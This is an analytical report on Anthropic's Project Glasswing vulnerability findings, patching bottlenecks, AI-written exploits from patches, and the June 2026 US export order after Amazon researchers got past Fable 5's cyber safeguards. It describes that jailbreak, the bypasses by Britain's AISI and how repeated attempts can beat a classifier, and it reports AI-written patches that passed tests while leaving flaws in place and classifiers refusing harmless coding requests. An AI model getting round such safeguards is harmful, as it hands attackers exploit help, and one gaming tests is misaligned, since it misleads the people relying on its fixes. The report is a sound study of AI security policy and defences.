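A head start protects people only if, before attackers have an equal tool, defenders find a flaw, report it to someone who can repair it, write the fix, and install it on the machines at risk. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws in open-source software that its models, including Mythos Preview, have found. The latest update is from 2 November.

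| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Finding flaws is now easier than checking and reporting them. Six security firms reproduce each possible flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the project's maintainers. By November they had checked about one in six of the possible flaws. Fewer than a third of the flaws they confirmed had reached maintainers this way, although some of the others were already known.

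Anthropic has tried to avoid this bottleneck by sending reports that no outside firm has checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a free scanner in October for projects that want every report immediately. Maintainers must then check the reports themselves, and their experiences have varied widely.

Of 34 reports from Anthropic published by the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By contrast, pancake, who develops radare2, a program for analysing other software, writes in *Myths in R2Land* (2026) that he received 372 well-written reports and found no false alarms among them. But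 he maintains more than a million lines of code largely alone, as a hobby, and the project's policy is to fix and disclose known flaws within 24 hours.

Writing fixes takes longer still. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. A large organisation can do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped it find in a single version of Firefox, but pancake notes that this took more than 100 developers about two months.

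AI can write patches too, but they are often bad. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known exploit without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, often repairing only some of the vulnerable code or adding a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and the study did not test Mythos Preview, but the results suggest that skilled engineers still have to check each patch.

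The last step is installation, and a published fix can put anyone who delays installing it at greater risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. This used to take experts days or weeks. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and it produced working exploits for eight of them, the first in under an hour. Mozilla typically puts a fix in its public code about 19 days before it releases the version of Firefox that contains it.

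Xiao and colleagues also gave the model 21 patches for Windows. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. A fast automatic update service takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. The experiments made the attacker's job somewhat easier than in practice, because the Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine on its own and the Windows exploits need an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Even so, patches are much safer to publish while attackers lack a model like this, and hospitals with medical devices they can update only a few times a year may still be exposed long after the fix is out.

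### What defenders have fixed

The best-known criticism of Project Glasswing comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives his breakdown of Anthropic's ledger, which lists findings individually: 217 flaws marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers and 193 waiting for Anthropic to report them. The fixed flaws are about 4% of the 5,083 that maintainers knew about.

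Anthropic's own total of 629 patched flaws, about 12% of those reported, is almost three times the 217 labelled "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that the 629 include the 217. Anthropic's total is the better measure of repairs because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" but not the ledger's "fixed" label, so it is unclear why 412 patched flaws lack that label.

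The trend also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. Over about the same period, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. At that pace, roughly 100 a month, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them, though some of those will turn out not to need a patch.

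Neither figure includes the flaws that partners fixed in their own software, and they usually do not have to report those fixes. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic selected these examples, and outsiders cannot check how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired.

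Claude's severity ratings may be too high. In April, experts hired by Anthropic gave the same rating as Claude to 89% of 198 flaws. But among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Maintainers know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, so their ratings are probably the better guide, though they have a reason to play down flaws they have no time to fix.

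### How many exploited flaws the fixes may have prevented

Attackers never use most software flaws, so the number of repairs greatly overstates the number of attacks prevented. Suppose attackers would eventually exploit 1.4% of the 5,083 flaws in VulnCheck's count, or 71 flaws. If the 217 fixed flaws were typical, they would include about three of the 71, and the other 68 would still be open.

The rate of exploitation appears lower in VulnCheck's records. By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them, or 0.45%. The table shows how the estimate changes with this rate and with Anthropic's count of fixes.

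| Share of flaws exploited | Using VulnCheck's 217 fixes | Using Anthropic's 629 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 3 of 71 | 9 of 71 |
| 0.45% | 1 of 23 | 3 of 23 |

These figures are for flaws, and a single flaw in popular software can let attackers into thousands of organisations, so preventing three could matter a great deal.

The estimates may be too low for several reasons. They leave out everything the partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious flaws when it sends out reviewed reports, and maintainers probably fix the worst ones first, so the repaired flaws are likely to be more attractive to attackers than average. Past rates of exploitation also come from a time when writing an exploit took scarce expertise. An attacker who can get one for $2,000 may use flaws that nobody would have bothered with before. The 0.45% rate may also be too low because many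 of the 442 flaws had been public for only a few months, and often had a patch from the start.

The estimates may also be too high. Maintainers would have fixed some of these flaws without Anthropic's help, and Garrity found 18 that they had patched before Anthropic reported them. A fix protects only the users who install it, and an attacker who studies the patch may exploit a flaw that would otherwise have stayed unknown. The largest error is probably the omission of the partners' own software, which would make the true number higher than the table suggests, but nobody outside those companies can say by how much.

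### How long the head start lasted

Defenders lose their head start when attackers can use an equally good model that complies with their requests. Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, doubts that defenders ever had much of a lead. He rejects the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and calls the project "a fantastic PR move". Anthropic had something to gain from publicity, since it filed to go public on 1 June.

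Schneier has a stronger case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Xiao and colleagues gave the same 18 Firefox patches to Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, with its safeguards turned off. Opus 4.8 worked out how to trigger 11 of the flaws, and Mythos Preview 14. But Opus 4.8 wrote only two working exploits, and none on Windows, while Mythos Preview wrote eight. Anthropic ran these tests itself. The developer of radare2 gives some independent support for the model's skill at finding flaws. He had already fixed everything that an OpenAI scanning programme found earlier in the year, and Anthropic's scan still found 372 more.

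Other American developers caught up within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, launched the same month, had similar abilities, according to the Financial Times, and OpenAI gave it to a larger group of trusted partners. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026) dates the announcement of a special version for selected defenders to about 30 April. In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Fable 5 is closely related to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has stronger built-in safeguards. Attackers could therefore access a related model about two months after Mythos Preview was announced, but they would have had to get past those safeguards to use it for hacking.

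Open-weight models matter more here because attackers can remove their safeguards. Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest American models in July, but in August Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because it thought the model was so good at hacking. If GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, defenders' head start over attackers who use open models lasted about five months; otherwise, it was longer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

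Five months is barely enough time for normal repairs. Under Anthropic's disclosure rules, maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw, and users can have another 45 days to install the patch before Anthropic publishes the details. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period would have ended on 20 August. Most reports went out much later. In early September, Anthropic's ledger showed about 2,300 flaws reported to maintainers, fewer than half the number in November. For the later reports, much or all of the head start may have passed before the maintainers knew about the flaw.

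### The case for a narrow release

Keeping the model from the general public was a reasonable choice in April. The model could write exploits for people with no training, and Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted. Wider access would also have done little to help open-source projects in the short run, because they already had more reports than they could handle. More users looking for flaws in curl, for example, would mostly have added to the reports Stenberg had to read.

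This argument is much weaker for organisations that maintain their own code. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a scanning tool that used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The businesses were faster largely because they could fix their own code without having to work through volunteer maintainers. A German bank with Mythos Preview could have done the same for its own payment software.

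Excluded allies got some protection from repairs to shared software such as Firefox, but nobody in Project Glasswing was going to check a German bank's in-house code or a records system used only in Danish hospitals. The patches also put outsiders at some risk if they were slow to install them. Outsiders could use public models to find many of the same flaws, but would have missed some of the hardest ones.

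Most maintainers of small projects would have benefited more from a colleague than from a copy of the model. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that can keep up with reports of serious flaws. The projects that most need help are therefore the least able to use the service. Since late October, curl has required people to report its minor and moderate flaws publicly because it was receiving so many reports. This saves the maintainers time but also shows attackers those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

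The evidence therefore supports withholding the model from the public more strongly than it supports making allied institutions wait until late May or June. Anthropic could have vetted a large European bank much as it vetted JPMorgan Chase. Adding partners would have created more accounts that could be stolen, and vetting takes staff, so a delay of some weeks may have been justified. But a two-month wait used up a large part of a head start that may have lasted only five months.

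In August Anthropic began to let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results without using the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). A customer can still misuse a list of flaws, particularly if it submits somebody else's code, but it cannot ask the model to plan an attack. Anthropic still limits Mythos 5.1, a later version, to a small set of vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

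## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Both products ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both products for everyone, including Americans. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use.

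| Date (Washington time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon's researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| 12 June, about 10pm | Anthropic has switched off both products |
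| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The weeks before the order

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", which kept its models out of military work. A White House official and David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, both denied that this dispute was connected to the June order. Their denials became harder to believe when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, as Rozenshtein notes.

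The expansion of Project Glasswing caused a second quarrel. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Citing the Washington Post, they write that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

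Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), White House officials say they had already threatened export controls when Anthropic did this, while a source close to Anthropic says it acted without any such threat. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the week of its release. Its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all developers' frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Politico's sources said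 the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the tests may not have been entirely Amazon's idea. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### Two accounts of 12 June

Officials say they tried for hours on Friday 12 June to get Anthropic to act. One told Politico that the government had begged the company to cooperate and used export controls only when that failed. Bracy repeats the remark in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Sacks says that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

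A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down, and cited a national security threat without describing it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, adds that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ninety minutes from 1pm is 2:30pm, and the order arrived almost three hours after that, so Anthropic had more time than the deadline suggests. Both sides also agree that they talked that day. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* ties the 90 minutes to the letter itself, but the letter took effect at once. Anthropic had already heard about the bypass from Amazon before the government called, so its complaint about a lack of warning applies only to the government's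 alarm. Even so, one afternoon is very little time to decide whether a flaw justifies withdrawing a product from what Anthropic called hundreds of millions of people.

The two sides still disagree about what officials offered. Sacks says officials let Anthropic choose between repair and withdrawal, while Anthropic's source says they demanded only withdrawal. Someone familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first said it would do nothing because the problem was not real. A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue. In its statement that night, Anthropic argued at length that the bypass was minor, without promising to fix it, which gives the officials' account some support.

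Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing that someone could get past its safeguards. Anthropic had said so at launch, and by its account the government explicitly approved the release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington national security institute CNAS, reports that Britain's AISI built its own bypass for single exchanges within hours, then extended it within days to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. It cites the technical document that Anthropic published with the model. Anyone in government who read that document knew that a skilled team could beat the safeguards. Amazon's finding could have changed the assessment of the risk only if it was easier to use or exposed something worse.

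Concern about Chinese access may also have motivated the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how they had learned this. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### The legal basis

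Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the order with a confidential "is informed" letter. The department did not publish it, so the first commentators had to guess at its basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive*, for example, pointed to a power over exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick had cited two provisions:

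- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which deals with exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.
- A section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Some accounts call the order a company-specific letter, and others call it a military-intelligence control. Both are right, because the order took the form of a letter and its authority came partly from the military-intelligence rule.

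According to Harvard Law Review, the department is unlikely to have relied on an entry in the control list, because the Trump administration had dropped the 2025 rule that created one for model weights. That entry, 4E091, was formally still on the list in June, but it would not have supported the order, because it did not cover hosted use and the 2025 rule exempted many of the allied companies and foreign staff that the order barred.

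The provisions that Lutnick did cite also fit the order badly. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he did not explain what they would use them for or mention Amazon's finding or cybersecurity. The best argument for applying the order worldwide is the one behind the 2025 chip rule, that a Chinese agency that cannot open an account in Beijing can open one through a front company in Toronto. That would justify checking foreign customers closely, but it is a weaker reason to bar all of them.

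The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees because the deemed-export rule treats a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco much like a customer in Paris. The department exempted these employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, so the company had to work on the safeguards for two weeks or more while part of its workforce had no access to the model.

Anthropic could not block only foreigners because it had never asked customers for their nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that opening an account takes little more than an email address, that a VPN disguises a user's location, and that an American could forward the model's answers to a foreigner. Anthropic's existing block on China relies on location and company ownership, neither of which shows a user's citizenship. A mistake could bring penalties, including criminal ones.

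After reading the letter, Amodei called Lutnick to say it would force both products offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If that is accurate, the department intentionally used a law about foreigners to withdraw the products from Americans too. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser to the department, wrote that export rules "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products", and that a government worried about dangerous models should ask Congress for a law to govern them.

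### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Officials had used "is informed" letters to restrict AI chips, but never to restrict an AI model, every foreigner in the world, or people who only use a model remotely. Some House members told the department in a letter that the order appeared to be a significant new application of its powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The order may not have covered hosted use. Lutnick's letter restricted "sending or taking" the model out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreign national, and answering a customer's questions may be neither. Phillips-Robins called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On his reading, Anthropic could have kept serving the public and barred only its foreign staff from accessing the weights. Few companies would have risked prosecution by relying on that reading on a Friday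 evening.

The department's past rules support Phillips-Robins. In 2016 its export bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because the technology has not yet been revealed to anyone. Another defence, according to Harvard Law Review, is the exemption for software that its maker has distributed widely, which might cover a product with as many users as Fable 5. Charlie Bullock of the AI law institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, because courts have treated published code as speech.

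The Treasury's sanctions powers would have been a closer precedent in one respect, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers.

Companies know that the department is willing to treat hosted access as an export, but no court appears to have decided whether the law allows this. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The department withdrew the order a week later.

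### The return in two stages

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The department then relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the power to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

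The annex replaced the nationality test with an employer test, which Anthropic could actually apply. A French citizen at a listed American bank could now use Mythos 5, but an American citizen at a French bank could not use it through work. This was much closer to how Anthropic had always run Project Glasswing, except that the government now held the list.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order for both products, which ended the licence requirement, but foreign members of Project Glasswing did not regain access to Mythos 5 that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to its domestic and international partners. Allied organisations kept waiting while Anthropic sought the government's agreement.

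### What Amazon's researchers had found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic said on 12 June that the researchers had essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix what was wrong with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

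To see why Fable 5 would refuse such a request in the first place, it helps to know how Anthropic filters cyber requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, read what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic sorts cyber work into four categories for them:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, or finding flaws that other public models miss | Block |
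| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other public models also find | Allow much of it, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk work that its classifiers block. A classifier cannot perfectly distinguish defenders from attackers, so Anthropic sets it to refuse many requests that are probably innocent in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gives a user access to work within the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

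Anthropic classes Amazon's bypass as minor, mainly on the basis of a comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything in the report. But the comparison covers only what Amazon extracted, and a bypass that produces a simple exploit once might produce a more sophisticated one on another attempt. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but it had an incentive to reach that conclusion, and Amazon's report is not public.

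Anthropic's descriptions of the incident also changed. On 12 June it wrote of a few minor, previously known flaws and did not mention the exploit. On 30 June it acknowledged the exploit but described the episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". But its own table of categories lists writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The safeguard therefore failed to block something it was meant to block, although a much weaker model could have written the same exploit.

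### The experts' open letter

On Sunday 14 June Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the total at nearly 150 two days later. The signatories included a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency and the chief executive of VulnCheck, a company that later became one of Project Glasswing's sharpest critics.

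The signatories made roughly this argument:

1. Fable 5 had reviewed code for flaws, which is defensive work that programmers need in order to repair old software.
2. Other models, including a Chinese one that anyone can download, do the same work. Anthropic's are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".
3. Removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore hardly hinders attackers, who can use the others.
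4. It does hinder defenders, because it takes the best models away from them while Chinese developers are only months behind.

Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, replied that the letter's claims contradict each other. The second and fourth are indeed hard to reconcile. If other models are about as good as Anthropic's, defenders can switch to them as easily as attackers can, so the order did defenders little harm. If Anthropic's models are much better, the order did hurt defenders, but officials also had more reason to worry about a bypass. Korman added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

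The evidence on exploits goes against the signatories. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox patches, Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order, criticised some of the signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

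The letter's argument still holds against this objection, but in a narrower form. The case for the recall depends on what the bypass released, and on the available evidence that was something ordinary, even though the model is extraordinary. An administration official answered this point, telling Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so the government would treat a weakness in its safeguards more seriously than the same weakness elsewhere. That is a reasonable policy for deciding which reports to investigate first, but it does not establish what this report had shown.

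The signatories probably overstated the loss to defenders as well. Fable 5 was designed to refuse much security work and had been available for less than four days. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. If Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, they returned to the model they had used until 9 June. Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired because of the order.

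### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's measurement. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

A figure like 99% describes single attempts. If exactly 99% of attempts failed, each independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says successful attempts may yield information too limited to help an attacker, and it also monitors accounts for repeated attempts. The figure doesn't cover other techniques, including variations that someone designs after studying the new filter.

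The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes the gain smaller still, because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit in Anthropic's comparison. A user whose request Fable 5 now refuses will often get a similar answer from Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's users can still get the behaviour that led to the order about as easily as before. The new classifier may still be worth having, because it makes it harder to use this route to reach the abilities that only Fable 5's underlying model has.

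The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers get more refusals. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier but didn't say how much more often this happens.

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", referring to both the old and the new safeguards. A US official told Axios that Anthropic came to Washington wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its first changes inadequate and made it do more. These accounts can both be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have a weakness that testers want fixed. If the official is right, outside testers got a better repair than Anthropic would have shipped alone,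 which is the clearest safety benefit anyone has attributed to the episode. Neither agency's results are public, so it is unknown how much better the repair was.

The repair also had little to do with the stated reason for the order. Lutnick had cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and he lifted the order after the export bureau evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two products, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But none of the changes Anthropic described involves checking who a customer is, so a Chinese intelligence officer could open a false account as easily as before and would only face a slightly stricter filter when using it.

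### Whether Anthropic could have made the repair without a shutdown

Anthropic could almost certainly have kept Fable 5 running, technically, while it prepared the new classifier. A classifier is separate from the hosted model, so a developer can replace it while customers keep using the model. Anthropic can also adjust the safety margin. On the afternoon of 12 June, it could have widened the margin to refuse nearly all requests to look for flaws in code, kept Fable 5 available for everything else, and narrowed the margin again once the new classifier was ready. That would have frustrated many programmers, but less than losing the model altogether.

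CNAS says a developer can respond to a jailbreak without cutting off the public, by patching it, fixing the safeguards more broadly, or limiting access to people who have proved their identity. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before the government chooses a response. If the agencies had done this before the order, they would have learned within days whether Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit.

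The stronger argument for the shutdown is that it gave Anthropic an incentive to take the problem seriously. Officials say that Anthropic dismissed the problem until it lost its product, then sent senior engineers to Washington and accepted two agencies' judgement of its work. Italy's block on ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI in 2023, but the Italian regulator published its conditions. Anthropic received a letter that did not describe the problem, so it first had to find out what would satisfy the government.

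A deadline backed by a credible threat might have worked as well. On 12 June, the department could have given Anthropic two weeks to satisfy CAISI and issued the order only if the company failed. Customers would have kept access to Fable 5 during that time, and the government would have kept its leverage. Attackers could have used the bypass for those two weeks, but its known results were also available from a free Chinese model. An immediate shutdown would have been easier to defend if officials had evidence that the bypass could do much worse, but they have not published any.

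The case for a shutdown was weaker for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 deliberately had fewer safeguards because Anthropic gave it to organisations it had vetted, so fixing Fable 5's filter did nothing for Mythos 5. Officials' real concern with Mythos 5 was who the partners were, as the dispute over the Korean company shows. They could have addressed that by asking Anthropic to remove partners from the list, as it had already done once at their request.

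Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could also discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, Nolan reports. The events that led to the recall began when Amazon tested a partner's product and reported what it found, which is what people in computer security want companies to do. Amazon employees joked that their employer had "snitched". Companies that find a bypass in the future may be more cautious about whom they tell.

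### What Anthropic promised

In return for having the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to actively look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW, which cites a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

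Anthropic's own list is more detailed. It promised to:

- give designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and lend them technical staff during the tests;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for independent testing;
- set up dedicated teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for it;
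- work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Much of this extends work that Anthropic had done with US agencies for nearly two years, or that Trump's executive order of 2 June already encouraged. Testing safeguards together with the model is the most useful item for safety, because the June dispute was about the safeguards, not what the model could do without them. All the promised access is for the US government. Anthropic had let AISI test Fable 5 before its launch, but the list doesn't commit the company to doing so again.

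The promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made them to a department that had just shown it could shut down the company's best products in an evening. Anthropic has argued that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law that requires a transparent process and decisions based on technical facts. The June settlement gave the government much of that power without such a law.

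### The jailbreak severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that officials and Anthropic had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published the proposal in early July. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help | Speeds up even expert attackers |
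| Breadth | Works for a single flaw or task | Works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula has underestimated the danger, for example because the jailbreak has no quick remedy, but they may not lower it.

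Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates how it is scored with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else would have rated high. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, since every security scanner already detects the flaw.

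Measuring a jailbreak's danger against what other models can already do is sensible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores. Anthropic's own tests found that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the bypass that led to the order would probably have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. An official who thought the bypass pointed to something worse would have to use the power to raise the level, and the scale does not specify who holds that power.

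CNAS had published a similar scheme a few days earlier, with government agencies as the assessors. Two of its four criteria, universality and diffusion, closely match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. The third is how dangerous the released content is, taking into account what is already available elsewhere, but the assessment continues even if all of it is. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic has no separate score for depth, although a jailbreak that lasts through a long task could help an attacker far more than one that yields a single answer.

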